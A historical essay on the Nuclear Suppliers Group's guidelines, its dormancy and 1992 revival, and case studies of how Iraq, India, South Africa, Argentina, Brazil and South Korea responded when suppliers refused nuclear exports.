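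The NSG's Trigger List covered technology from the start, including the know-how to operate a centrifuge plant. It did not include dual-use items, and the negotiators knew this was a gap.

Vest, who supported the guidelines, gave Kissinger a fair assessment of what they could do. He wrote that they closed many loopholes in earlier agreements and put France and West Germany on record in favour of restricting sensitive technology, but warned that they could not stop a country from developing nuclear capabilities by itself.

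The group then grew from seven members to fifteen. Members considered inviting Australia, which had uranium to sell, but decided that they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. They also discussed inviting developing countries that bought nuclear technology, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision.

Britain tried again in November 1976 to make safeguards on a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of supply. But Jimmy Carter had just won the American presidential election, and the American delegates said they could not make or accept proposals until he took office. The meeting made little progress, by the chairman's own account in *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023).

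The suppliers had kept the guidelines secret, which was becoming difficult. Companies needed to know the rules to follow them, and press leaks were encouraging talk of a cartel. The State Department hesitated to publish guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards, but decided that secrecy was doing more harm. In September 1977 the suppliers agreed to send the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978.

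### Why the group stopped meeting

The last full meeting for more than thirteen years was held on 20 and 21 September 1977. A working group met in mid-1978 to discuss goods that carried obligations to several suppliers at once, which may be why Burr's commentary dates the end of the talks to 1978.

France had little reason to continue with the group. Carter's diplomats had reversed Kissinger's policy and were now lobbying for full-scope safeguards, which France and West Germany still opposed. French officials, worried about isolation, talked of leaving. They argued that the group had achieved its purpose and that another meeting would only revive the suspicion that suppliers were working together against everyone else. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, had already warned the British that publishing the guidelines could help France claim that the group's work was complete.

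Carter's priorities also drew attention away from the group. He was most concerned about reprocessing, and in April 1977 he announced that the United States would give up its plans for commercial reprocessing. To persuade other governments, his administration proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a large technical study of reactors, fuel supplies and ways of handling used fuel. Nye reported opposition to holding another suppliers' meeting before the study was finished. He later told Stewart that INFCE had kicked the full-scope question "into the long grass".

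The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) ended in the early 1980s without finding a technical fix for proliferation or showing that reprocessing was useless.

Stewart places most of the responsibility on France. He is clearly right about full-scope safeguards, but the records he cites are less clear about the meetings. In May 1978 the French told the British that they saw no need for an autumn meeting but would not block one if the others generally wanted it. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union all wanted one. With firm American support they might well have got it, even if it had covered only dual-use items and not full-scope safeguards.

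### The French plant that Pakistan did not get

Pakistan tested the new rules almost immediately, because it was trying to buy the means to produce both plutonium and enriched uranium. It had a contract with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma, which would separate plutonium from spent fuel. It was also buying parts and equipment for enrichment from many companies, often ones that made goods for ordinary industry.

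The French contract ended slowly. In January 1977 British officials thought that France had signalled its willingness to cancel as clearly as it could, but that Pakistan would not yield before its March election. Stewart writes that France told Pakistan of its decision that March, but American cables published by the National Security Archive (2011) show French and American diplomats still discussing in September 1978 how to confirm that the deal was over. The French refused to put this in writing because the Gaullist opposition would have attacked them for it.

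France gave up the sale because of American pressure and because its own officials had concluded that Pakistan wanted the plant only for weapons. The guidelines did not force France to cancel. The contract predated them, Kissinger had promised that they would not apply retroactively, and even for new sales they called only for restraint.

The Trigger List mattered more in what followed. By September 1978 the French had heard that Pakistan meant to finish the plant by itself and that it had been making enquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. On 4 November the State Department asked twelve supplier governments to be vigilant. Reprocessing equipment was already on the list, so the Americans did not have to persuade anyone that it was sensitive. Most replies were cooperative, though several governments were surprised to hear what Pakistan was doing.

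According to one account that the Archive cites, Chashma remained an empty shell for decades. Another describes it as partly built and notes that nobody knows how much technology France had already transferred.

### The inverters that Britain could not stop

An inverter controls the speed of a motor by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. Factories use inverters for many purposes, and centrifuge plants need them too, although only certain high-frequency models are suitable.

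By October 1975, British and Dutch officials connected with Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, knew that Pakistan had approached Emerson, an American firm with a factory in England, about inverters. Stewart gives a later date, 1976, for British knowledge of Pakistan's interest in them. The officials proposed no further action, judging by the summary of *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023). The first warning therefore came before the suppliers had finished their list, but these records do not show whether it reached the negotiators.

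In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson, ostensibly for an ordnance factory. Officials suspected that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant but found no power in British law to stop the sale. Even equipment specially designed for centrifuges was not under British export control at the time of that first purchase, as a minister told Parliament two years later (Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978)). Britain, which chaired the NSG, had not yet put the group's list fully into its own law.

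Emerson then received a second Pakistani enquiry. In March 1978 the British embassy in Washington asked whether the Americans thought the Trigger List covered inverters. A State Department official replied that inverters might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of the list. He added that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges (Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*).

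British ministers and officials then spent months deciding whether to impose a control of their own. One objection was that inverters had many innocent uses, several countries made them, and refusing this order might only delay Pakistan (*Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023)). The Foreign Office did not really dispute this. It recognised that Pakistan could make inverters itself and thought that delay might be the best available result (*Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023)). In October 1978 the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, gave way. He still doubted that the control would work and worried about its effect on other trade, but he saw no other practical way to stop the shipment.

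The control took effect on 9 November 1978. Frank Allaun, the Labour MP who had pursued the matter in Parliament, said a third of the order had gone to Pakistan by then. The minister who answered him in July 1979 did not address the claim (Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979)). The National Security Archive also cites accounts that the control came too late to stop a shipment.

A British control on inverters was of little use if Pakistan could order them elsewhere. Britain therefore appealed to five countries that it believed made suitable inverters (France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United States and West Germany), and then to six more that might be able to make them. It did not approach the Soviet Union, an NSG member, because British officials feared that Moscow would use the information to improve its own position in Pakistan.

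The replies were generally helpful, but they did not establish a common rule. Spain agreed that suppliers should close every loophole. The British suspected that Sweden would be reluctant to extend its controls without more specific information. West Germany considered its existing controls more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought significant dual-use technology there. The Americans had to approach the West Germans repeatedly before they halted inverter exports.

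### What the two cases suggest about listing

Listing an item clearly saved time. For reprocessing equipment, governments could begin by discussing Pakistan, while for inverters they first had to discuss whether anyone should control them at all. Britain introduced its first control more than two years after it discovered the 1976 purchase. It is less clear that listing explains why suppliers stopped the reprocessing equipment but not the inverters.

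But the goods differed in other ways. A reprocessing plant is a large project with a single main supplier, and a foreign government can put pressure on that supplier's government. These features made reprocessing plants easy to list as well as easy to stop. Inverters came from several countries, and each sale was small. Listing them in 1975 would probably have helped, but they would still have been harder to control than a reprocessing plant.

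The best contemporary assessment comes from Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He reported in August 1981 that Washington had made about 300 diplomatic appeals to stop nuclear-related sales to Pakistan. He considered the campaign relatively successful against enrichment but less so against reprocessing. His examples included centrifuge parts from Switzerland and France, though 1,000 of the French parts had got through.

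Williamson's agency helped to run the campaign, so he was partly judging his own work. His measure of success was also modest. The aim was to delay Pakistan by forcing it to make things for itself while its engineering was weak, so the appeals could be working even if the programme was moving forward. Stewart writes that Pakistan had functional centrifuges by 1978, before most of those appeals. In December 1978 the CIA warned that Pakistan might obtain the main components it still lacked.

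The Carter administration also lowered its expectations. It could not persuade Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, to freeze the enrichment programme, and it did not want to break with a country it regarded as an important ally. Burr (2019) concludes in *Maintain Impediments* that by mid-1979 Washington was settling for obstacles to the programme and reserving a tough response for a nuclear test.

### What changed in 1991 and 1992

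British officials kept trying to fill the gap during the 1980s. In 1981 they proposed controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, which had more members than the NSG and a basis in the treaty. Its mandate did not cover dual-use goods, so the results were limited. Some governments controlled particular dual-use items on their own, and coverage varied widely between countries.

The NSG's members met again in The Hague in March 1991. The immediate reason was the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use controls, later disputed the idea that Iraq had revealed the dual-use problem. The British files back his view that suppliers already knew about it and that the Gulf War supplied the political support for a quick agreement.

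The end of the Cold War had also changed the negotiations. CoCom was dropping some nuclear-related goods from its list, which gave Western governments another reason to want a replacement. Moscow had at first suggested a new forum that would include major customers such as India, but it accepted the NSG's return.

The most important change was in France's position. By March 1991 France was ready to accept full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering its stance on the NPT, which it joined in August 1992. Stewart explains that once France was inside the treaty, it no longer had grounds to call the condition discriminatory, and full-scope safeguards would not disrupt trade among the members. France formally joined four months after the NSG adopted the rule, so its decision to join must have mattered more than the accession itself.

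The members reached agreement in Warsaw between 31 March and 3 April 1992. Most of them, including the United States and Germany, already required full-scope safeguards under national policy, but British officials noted that the terms varied and that implementation had been "patchy". The Warsaw rule turned these national policies into a common standard.

Dual-use controls took more work because some industry had a stake in every item on the proposed list. A working group met four times between the Hague meeting and January 1992 and reached a consensus by February. Some objections were unrelated to trade. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, worried that other members would apply the new controls to nuclear-weapon states and make it harder to buy parts for British weapons.

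The members also agreed to meet at least once a year, exchange information and notify each other when they refused a dual-use export. The notices circulated slowly at first, and the members later moved to a computerised system. By June 1993 the group had 29 members (*Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023)).

For enrichment and reprocessing technology, they kept the old promise of restraint until 2011.

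### Did the group work before 1992?

Stewart argues that it did not, because it lacked the main parts of a working system: full-scope safeguards, dual-use controls, regular meetings and a way to share information. Burr gives more weight to the founding, describing the NSG as an important and enduring institution and the 1978 guidelines as a reference for export policy even while the group was not meeting. Isabelle Anstey's 2018 article, which Stewart cites, examines how the two supplier groups agreed their lists in the 1970s, the part of their work that they did complete.

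These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Burr also describes the early NSG as a lowest-common-denominator arrangement, and Stewart accepts that the guidelines reduced the risk from goods on the list. Stewart is right that the machinery was missing, and he argues convincingly that the NSG became a complete system in 1992.

He also claims that an NSG which had kept meeting would probably have coordinated controls on the goods Pakistan and Iraq were buying. This is harder to accept in full. The group held full meetings in November 1976, April 1977 and September 1977, after Britain knew about the inverters, but did not seriously discuss dual-use controls at any of them. When Britain did act, it bypassed the group, partly to avoid telling the Soviet Union and partly because France preferred informal approaches. On the other hand, the State Department was planning to put "grey area" items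 on an NSG agenda in March 1978, and the group never met to discuss them. Regular meetings would probably have brought controls sooner, but it's much less clear that the controls would have come before Pakistan had what it needed.

Diplomatic records are good evidence of what officials knew, when they knew it and why they said they were acting. They can also establish that a government stopped a particular shipment. Judging how much difference that made requires evidence from the buyer's side, such as whether Pakistani engineers found a substitute and how long it took them. British and American files contain only outsiders' estimates of this.

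Even the American record is incomplete. Burr told reporters he feared someone had destroyed a missing 1978 US report that might have revealed more about the activities of A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme (Dawn).

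## Histories of weapons programmes that were refused supplies

Of the countries that suppliers refused, Iraq has left the most internal evidence of its programme. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council made it admit inspectors with much wider powers than ordinary safeguards give, and they took some 70,000 pages of its records in one inspection. South Africa later voluntarily opened its former programme to inspectors. India, Argentina and Brazil have disclosed less, and much of what is known about South Korea's programme comes from American files.

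| Country | Supplies refused, withdrawn or given up | What the government did next | How long it took | What ended or completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A replacement for its French reactor, bombed in 1981; enriched uranium from Brazil | Tried several enrichment methods in secret | Nine years to a partly working plant | War and inspections, 1991 |
| India | Canadian reactor technology and American reactor fuel, after 1974 | Built its own reactors and heavy water plants | Eleven years to a new plutonium reactor | Weapons tests, 1998 |
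| South Africa | American reactor fuel, from the mid-1970s | Carried on with an enrichment process it already had | First highly enriched uranium in 1978 | Six weapons, dismantled by 1991 |
| Argentina | American enriched uranium for research reactors, 1978 | Built an enrichment plant in secret | Five years to the announcement, with little output afterwards | Joint inspections with Brazil, 1991 |
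| Brazil | Urenco's centrifuge technology, mid-1970s | Bought another German process, then developed centrifuges | About eight years from 1979 | Joint inspections with Argentina, 1991 |
| South Korea | A French reprocessing plant, January 1976 | Suspended its weapons programme | Eleven months | American pressure, December 1976 |

### Iraq after the loss of its reactor

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted full-scope safeguards, so it already met the condition for supply that suppliers debated throughout the 1970s. France sold it a research reactor, Osirak, for the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, before it started up.

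Historians disagree about what the bombing interrupted. Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Reiter doubts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the attack delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. The former inspectors Davis and Kay, writing in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* in 1992, thought Iraq's original intentions for the reactor were still unknown.

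Iraq then tried to get the reactor rebuilt. Its talks with France broke down in the mid-1980s, and Iraqi engineers began to study a heavy-water research reactor of their own. The government let the project lapse in mid-1988, while it was still being studied, because enrichment had priority for resources, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). Iraqi chemists secretly separated five or six grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, far less than the kilograms needed for a bomb.

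Losing a foreign reactor closed Iraq's plutonium route to a weapon for at least a decade. Export controls were only partly responsible, because Israel destroyed the original reactor and France had its own commercial and political reasons for not replacing it.

### A method that nobody controlled

According to Davis and Kay, Iraq began exploring electromagnetic separation in 1982 and took up four other enrichment methods at the same time. Two of these, chemical and laser enrichment, never got beyond laboratory work and plans for a pilot plant.

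Gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, is the enrichment method that export controls most plausibly put out of reach. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that they had decided against it partly because they expected that buying the equipment would attract attention. The IAEA later heard a technical explanation too: Iraqi engineers had made a promising barrier but failed to copy the compressors, and they stopped work in 1989 to concentrate on centrifuges. The two explanations are compatible, since fear of attracting attention would explain why the engineers tried to copy the compressors instead of ordering them.

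Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. The United States used it during the Second World War, then abandoned it as too expensive. According to *EMIS Procurement*, in the Institute for Science and International Security's series Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, Iraq chose the method in 1981 because most of the information was public, the equipment was within reach of Iraqi industry, and suppliers had not put the main items on their control lists. The programme's technical leader, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, had also worked with magnets and accelerators in Europe.

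The control lists helped to steer Iraq towards EMIS, an inefficient method that slowed its weapons programme. But nobody was watching for that method, and foreign governments learned of Iraq's EMIS programme only after the Gulf War.

Iraq built the main EMIS plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. A Yugoslav state company built the Tarmiya buildings, believing they were for heavy military manufacturing. Iraqi factories made the separators' small components and did the final machining of large ones such as the magnet poles, which Iraq had ordered from abroad in rough form. Davis and Kay found the engineering excellent, but the plant depended on imports throughout.

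The magnets needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron. European companies supplied 3,600 tonnes for Tarmiya, and Iraq said it had made about 2,000 tonnes itself by 1991, together a little over half the total. Foreign contractors had built Iraq a foundry by 1988, but the contract did not include the know-how for this type of iron, and the foundry could not make it until June 1990. Tarmiya also needed almost 1,500 specialised power supplies. Iraq imported about 40 and copied them, though most of the parts in the copies still came from abroad. When asked whether Iraq could have made them from scratch, Jaffar suggested that it would have been very difficult.

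Iraq made little effort to produce goods it could easily import. It tried to make graphite in 1988, with poor results, and gave up the following year because foreign companies were selling it all the graphite it wanted. The Iraqi record does not show whether a refusal would have forced Iraq to keep trying or delayed the plant.

Tarmiya had room for 70 separators in its main hall. Workers began installing them in January 1990 at about one a month, and eight were running when the war began a year later, all below their design performance. According to Iraq's declaration, the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 4%, about the level of power-reactor fuel. It had produced less than a gram enriched above 10%.

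### Why inspectors and intelligence agencies missed it

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year throughout this period. Leslie Thorne, who led one of the post-war inspection teams, explains in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Routine inspections did not cover the rest. Iraq also held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some from its own phosphate ores and some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal.

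The first post-war inspection team went to Tarmiya in May 1991 looking for centrifuges. Iraqi officials told them that the site made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that its electrical supply was far too large for that. A defector then described a huge electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project, and veterans of the American wartime programme studied the team's photographs. In June, inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of about a hundred lorries carrying the project's magnets away from a military camp. Iraq declared the programme on 7 July.

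Experts had discounted EMIS because the United States had abandoned it. Thorne objected to the phrase "obsolete process" because modern computers and accelerator technology had improved the method, and a government that wants a bomb may not care what each kilogram costs. Suppliers had based their lists on what an efficient industry would use.

### Centrifuges and the Germans who helped

Iraq's centrifuge programme evaded existing export controls. Davis and Kay found controlled special steel, machines and rotors in Iraq "in abundance", from a wide range of Western suppliers. Because middlemen had handled much of the trade, the inspectors cautioned that a manufacturer's name on a machine did not prove the manufacturer had knowingly sold it to Iraq.

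Iraq's serious work on gas centrifuges began in 1987 with an old, publicly documented design from an American university. By early 1988 the test machines were performing badly. Iraq had meanwhile bought half of H+H Metalform, a small German company that made machines for shaping precision tubes. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, traces what followed using trial evidence and interviews with the participants.

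Chance played a large part. In 1988 Walter Busse, a retired specialist who had run centrifuge production for Urenco at the German firm MAN, telephoned H+H about a problem the Brazilian navy was having with an H+H machine. H+H's co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, feared for his reputation in Brazil, so he put Busse on the payroll. Soon H+H's Iraqi partner asked Hinze whether he knew anyone who could help with precision parts. Busse went to Baghdad and recommended a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, who felt that MAN had underpaid and undervalued him.

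In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Iraq with a thick stack of documents, including classified designs for early Urenco-type machines. Iraqi officials said the visit gave them "a clear road" to a much better centrifuge. They were probably right, because they had mainly lacked knowledge. They had money and machine tools, but had made almost no progress in a year of working on their own.

Iraq needed more than the designs to build centrifuges. H+H agreed to supply about 50 rotors, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, but could not make them accurately enough, which delayed the programme. A tube-forming machine that Iraq ordered in December 1988 arrived a year later. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it was still developing the centrifuge and planning the factories to mass-produce it.

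The UN embargo that followed the invasion interrupted Iraq's buying in a way that ordinary licensing had not. In mid-1990 Iraq had ordered a machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors. The machine left Switzerland in February 1991 and got as far as Jordan, where the IAEA traced it in November 1995.

A German court convicted senior H+H officials in 1994 for illegal exports of arms and missile technology. Prosecutors learned the details of the centrifuge assistance in 1995 and 1996 but brought no further charges against the company's staff.

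Western governments also approved a good deal of trade with Iraq until the embargo. The US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them dual-use, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. Davis and Kay suggest that America's tilt towards Iraq in its war with Iran may have made this easier. Because nobody was operating a strict system of dual-use controls in the 1980s, we can learn little from Iraq's case about how one would have performed.

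### How near Iraq was to a weapon

Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon or more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, according to the summary of their reports in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. They disagreed about how much longer Iraq would have needed to build a weapon.

In 1988 Iraq planned to have its first weapon in 1991. Davis and Kay estimated that the country was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, or between mid-1992 and mid-1993 counting from the war. In 1996, after Iraq had handed over many more documents, the IAEA thought it reasonable to suppose that Iraq would not have had a device using home-produced uranium before late 1992. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks estimates that Tarmiya would have been in full operation by the mid-1990s, and that centrifuge plants could have been producing enough enriched uranium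 for several weapons a year at about the same time.

The later dates look more realistic. At one separator a month, Tarmiya's main hall would not have been full until late 1995, though Iraqi engineers were assembling another 17, so the pace might have increased. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 working as designed, and the plant also needed a second stage of enrichment that the engineers had never tested.

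Feeding partly enriched uranium into the separators at Tarmiya could have more than tripled the plant's output. Iraq said that it asked Brazil for about five tonnes of this uranium, free of safeguards, in December 1989 or January 1990. Brazil had such uranium from China but declined to sell it. Iraq is the only source for this refusal, which probably did more to slow Iraq's bomb programme than any Western government's refusal of a dual-use licence. Brazil was not then a member of either supplier group.

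Iraq's quickest route to a weapon used highly enriched uranium that it had legally imported from France and the Soviet Union, under safeguards, as fuel for its research reactors. In August or September 1990 the government began a crash programme to seize this fuel and turn it into a single weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* judges that the project would have finished no earlier than 1991. The Gulf War stopped it, and inspectors later found the fuel and shipped it out. Safeguards had given Iraq a reason to leave the fuel alone for years, but they could not remove the fuel once the government decided to break its promise.

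According to the Washington Institute, the most significant gap in the inspectors' knowledge was how close Iraq had come to building a weapon, because documents on the matter were missing. But in every estimate, fissile material was what Iraq lacked. It had spent perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and employed some 27,000 people without making enough for one bomb. Export controls contributed to this failure, as did what Braut-Hegghammer calls the programme's gross inefficiencies.

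### India after 1974

India already had what it needed to make a plutonium bomb when its suppliers cut off supplies. The CIRUS reactor, which produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, was in India, so Canada could stop helping but could not take the reactor back. India also made its own fuel for CIRUS and had its own reprocessing plant.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it permanently in 1976. The civil programme suffered most. Canadian engineers had been helping to build two power reactors in Rajasthan, and Indian engineers had to finish the second without them. It began commercial operation in 1981, several years late. India then repeated the design near Madras, where it opened reactors in 1984 and 1986.

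Heavy water was the worst bottleneck. These reactors need hundreds of tonnes of it, and India's new plants ran late and worked badly. An explosion damaged the Baroda plant in 1977. India bought some heavy water from the Soviet Union, which insisted on safeguards, and obtained more through less open channels.

The United States had promised fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur in India, but a 1978 US law made full-scope safeguards a condition of such exports. After a long dispute, the United States let France take over the supply in 1982. When France adopted the same condition in the 1990s, China began supplying the fuel, and the reactors kept running.

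In the 1980s India's atomic energy department planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had less than 3,000 by then. Foreign refusals were one cause, but India's small reactors, poor construction management and shortage of money would have produced a shortfall anyway. The later uranium shortage is easier to attribute to suppliers, because India has little good ore and the NSG's 1992 rule kept the country out of the world uranium market. Its reactors were running at about half their capacity in 2008, just before the NSG exempted India.

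The weapons programme suffered much less. In 1985 India started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor that it had designed and built without safeguards. Dhruva had early faults and took until 1988 to reach full power, but it gave India several times as much plutonium as before. India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998.

Indian leaders let 24 years pass between the tests mainly for political reasons, so the gap should not be counted as a delay that suppliers imposed. In 1995 the government prepared a test but called it off after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington protested. By then India had possessed usable weapons for several years.

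The cut-off also left India with a group of power reactors that inspectors could not enter, because India had built them alone and had no obligation to give anyone access. If Canada had stayed, it would have insisted on safeguards for the reactors it helped to build, as it did in Rajasthan.

### South Africa's own enrichment process

South Africa had plenty of uranium as a by-product of its gold mining, and began research on enrichment in the 1960s. Its prime minister announced in 1970 that scientists had found a new method. The method spins uranium gas at high speed inside a fixed tube, so it needs no rotor, but it uses enormous amounts of electricity. A West German process works on related principles, and historians still dispute how much the South Africans drew on it.

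The United States began refusing supplies after this decision. In the mid-1970s it stopped supplying highly enriched fuel for South Africa's research reactor, and later it withheld fuel for the French-built power station at Koeberg. South Africa found fuel for Koeberg in Europe, and eventually made research reactor fuel in its own pilot plant at Valindaba.

The same plant made the highly enriched uranium for South Africa's weapons. It delivered the first of this uranium in January 1978, about seven years after construction began. A chemical accident shut the plant down in 1979, and it did not produce highly enriched uranium again until 1981. South Africa had completed six weapons and started on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. It dismantled the weapons, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993.

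South Africa, with a middle-sized economy, managed the hardest step in building a bomb, enriching uranium, using a process that no exporter was selling. Its plant was slow, unreliable and very expensive to run, though it produced enough enriched uranium for a small arsenal. However, South African industry had also bought pumps, instruments and machinery abroad for years before the arms embargo and nuclear restrictions tightened, so the case is a poor guide to what a country could do if controls applied from the beginning.

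It is also hard to argue that the refusals caused South Africa to build weapons. American officials hoped that withholding fuel would bring the country into the NPT, but it stayed out for more than a decade. The government gave up its weapons when the Soviet threat in southern Africa had receded and apartheid was ending.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina is the clearest case of a government that was refused a nuclear supply and built a plant to make its own. It ran research reactors on American enriched uranium and wanted to export similar reactors. The American law of 1978 cut off the fuel because Argentina had neither joined the NPT nor accepted full-scope safeguards. That year, Argentina's Atomic Energy Commission secretly began building a gaseous diffusion plant to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The commission announced the plant in November 1983, three weeks before a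 civilian president replaced the military government.

Officials said that the plant was for reactor fuel and that the Americans had left them no choice. The first claim may be true, since nobody has produced evidence of a decision to build a bomb. But Argentina did have a choice, because it could have accepted inspection. Pilcaniyeu never worked well, and it had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium when Argentina stopped running it at the end of the 1980s.

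A government's refusal to supply also had less effect when other governments were willing to sell. Canada demanded full-scope safeguards when it offered Argentina a power reactor in 1979, and lost the order to West Germany, which did not require them.

Brazil wanted centrifuge technology in its 1975 deal with West Germany, but Urenco's other owners refused to share it. The Germans instead offered their own process, which forces gas through curved nozzles and had never worked on an industrial scale. Brazil spent heavily on it and got almost nothing. From 1979 its navy pursued centrifuges separately, outside safeguards, and in 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium.

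The navy's machines still had problems at the time. Hinze, who visited in 1987 and again in 1989 or 1990, told the Institute that the Brazilians were struggling to make rotors on his company's equipment, which he said the company had supplied for making rocket parts. As a salesman, he had a motive to disparage a rival, but the problem he described is common in centrifuge work.

The refusals do not explain why neither Argentina nor Brazil built a weapon. Each had feared the other's programme, but once both had civilian governments, their presidents began visiting each other's secret plants, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint inspection agency. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Slow progress at Pilcaniyeu and in the Brazilian navy's workshops gave the politicians time to reach the 1991 agreement. The refusals had also pushed both countries into building unsafeguarded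 enrichment plants, which were the main problem the agreement had to address.

### South Korea: a refused plant and an ally's pressure

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, told Korean journalists that he had directed scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, according to a report for Henry Kissinger in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). American intelligence first estimated that the country could produce a device by 1980. South Korea lacked a way to separate plutonium and was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant.

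The United States pressed both the seller and the buyer to stop the sale. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) recounts that Canada and France cooperated. Canada had its own leverage because South Korea wanted to buy a Canadian power reactor. In Seoul, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, led the effort to get Park to give up the contract.

The pressure covered much more than reprocessing. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* describes draft instructions for the embassy in Seoul to warn the Koreans that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, in particular a pending loan for their second American-built power reactor. The alliance added to the pressure, because South Korea relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence against the North. Park told *The Washington Post* in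 June 1975 that his country would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the American umbrella were removed (*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*).

Korean officials denied any military purpose and resisted. American diplomats thought some of this was bluff and that Seoul expected Washington to back down. They also admitted, in a document from the National Security Archive, that American leverage was weaker to the extent that Korea could turn to other sources. Korea would have less reason to fear losing American reactors if it could buy French ones.

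This is why nobody can neatly divide the credit between refusal and pressure. Without French and Canadian cooperation, Park could have responded to American pressure by buying elsewhere. He could also have built a small reprocessing plant at home if France had refused to sell but the United States had not pressed him. South Korea withdrew from the purchase and France let it do so, so it is not quite accurate to say that France refused.

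According to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park authorised the weapons programme in late 1974 and ended negotiations for a French reprocessing plant in January 1976 to avoid friction with the United States. He did not suspend the programme until December 1976, under intense American pressure. Losing the plant was not enough by itself to end the programme, which continued for eleven months after the negotiations ended. But Park had less to give up in December than he would have had with a French plant under construction.

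South Korea later built one of the world's largest nuclear power industries without a reprocessing plant. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a very small amount of uranium in 2000, in laboratory experiments it had not declared at the time. The agency found no sign that the experiments had continued.

### What the estimates of delay measure

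Published estimates mostly measure how far a programme was from a weapon, not how long export controls delayed it. The IAEA's estimate for an Iraqi weapon, late 1992, is at least a year later than Iraq planned, but the plan was probably unrealistic, and the delay was due to bad management and the 1990 embargo as well as missing imports. The American estimate for a South Korean weapon, 1980, assumed that the programme would go ahead. South Korea missed that date, but the estimate doesn't show why.

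A better measure would compare the same programme with and without a particular input, and Iraq comes closest to allowing that comparison. Its engineers struggled with a public centrifuge design for about a year, then changed course within months of receiving the classified documents. Those documents must have saved them years, though nobody knows how many, and keeping them secret until 1988 had delayed Iraq by a similar amount. The control was German industrial secrecy, which failed because of two dissatisfied or needy specialists.

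*Preventing Illegal Exports*, a review of several procurement cases, finds that programmes have generally needed more foreign help to enrich uranium than to separate plutonium. The six histories fit this only loosely. South Africa enriched uranium with comparatively little help, while India, which chose plutonium, had started with a Canadian reactor. The review attributes how much help a state gets to its skill in buying, the effectiveness of controls, and luck in finding a willing seller, which Busse's telephone call illustrates well.

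### Chosen cases and interested witnesses

These six countries are not a random sample, because historians write about programmes that got far enough to leave plants or documents or to alarm allies. A government that asked about an enrichment plant in 1978, learned that nobody would sell one and dropped the idea would not appear in these histories, even though stopping a programme that early is the best result export controls can achieve. The selection therefore probably makes controls look weaker than they were.

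There is also an opposite bias, towards giving suppliers too much credit. South Korea, Argentina and Brazil all stopped their programmes after suppliers had acted, but each also had a large change in its politics or its alliances. We cannot observe what Argentina would have done if the United States had kept supplying fuel.

Almost every insider had a reason to slant their account. Indian and Argentine officials gained prestige from the story that foreign refusals had made their countries self-reliant. Hinze said the Iraqis never directly asked him for help with centrifuges, but Adel Ali Ridha, a senior official in the Iraqi programme, said he had asked Hinze for that help. Hinze's version deserves more suspicion because he had faced prosecution, but Iraqi officials also had reason to present foreigners as willing partners.

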